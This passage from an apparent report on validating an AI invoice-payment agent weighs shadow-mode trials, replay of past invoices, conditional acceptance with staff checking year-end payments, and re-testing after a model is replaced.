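Paying a company's own bills is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 60 would not limit the invoice trial. The company also has little reason to copy that limit for shadow mode, in which the agent's mistakes harm nobody. A limit makes sense once the agent pays real bills, but a limit in money would be better than one in months. For example, the company could stop the test once the agent's mistakes have cost €10,000.

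Suppose the company has finished its 90-day trial, which ran from February to April. It receives 80,000 invoices a year, 1,600 of them at year-end, and its staff spend five minutes on each. These are its options from May:

| Option | Further cost | Year-ends observed |
|---|---|---|
| Continue shadow mode to a six-month limit | 1,700 staff hours | 0 |
| Continue shadow mode through December | 4,400 staff hours | 1 |
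| Replay five years of invoices | 6 days of computing, with 50 copies of the agent | 5 |
| Accept the agent for ordinary days, with staff checking every year-end invoice | 130 staff hours | 1 |

A six-month limit is the worst choice for this trial, since it takes 1,700 hours and still ends in July. Replay takes little work if the company saved its ledger at each year-end, and may be impossible if it didn't. A bank's old records show which borrowers defaulted, but old invoices show only what the staff did, so the company has to run the agent on them to find out what the agent would have done.

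Conditional acceptance costs far less than waiting because staff check only the 2% of invoices for which the trial provided no evidence. The company can copy the engineers' list of deferred tests and add a restriction to each one. The entry for year-end could list the head of accounts as responsible and require staff to approve every payment from 15 December to 15 January. If nobody runs the test, the restriction should stay in place. This is easier to enforce in software than in a building, where the owner would have to keep tenants from turning on the air conditioning. Like the trial log, the list can include only events that someone has thought of, so staff should still check unfamiliar kinds of invoice.

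The agent may also change before the test takes place. A building that passes its heating test in January is the same building in July, but a developer may replace a language model in that time. ASHRAE's *HVAC Commissioning* describes repeating commissioning when a building's use changes or problems appear. The company would similarly have to repeat its tests after changing models, including any year-end test the old model had passed. Replay makes this practical, because the company can run the new model on the same five year-ends within days.

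If the model stays the same and the first year-end goes well, the company must then decide how far to relax the checks. One clean year-end would justify three more without full checks under the method that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose for self-driving cars, with the same 80% belief and 10% risk as before. If the company has no good grounds for the 80% belief, staff should check the second year-end too, which would take another 130 hours.
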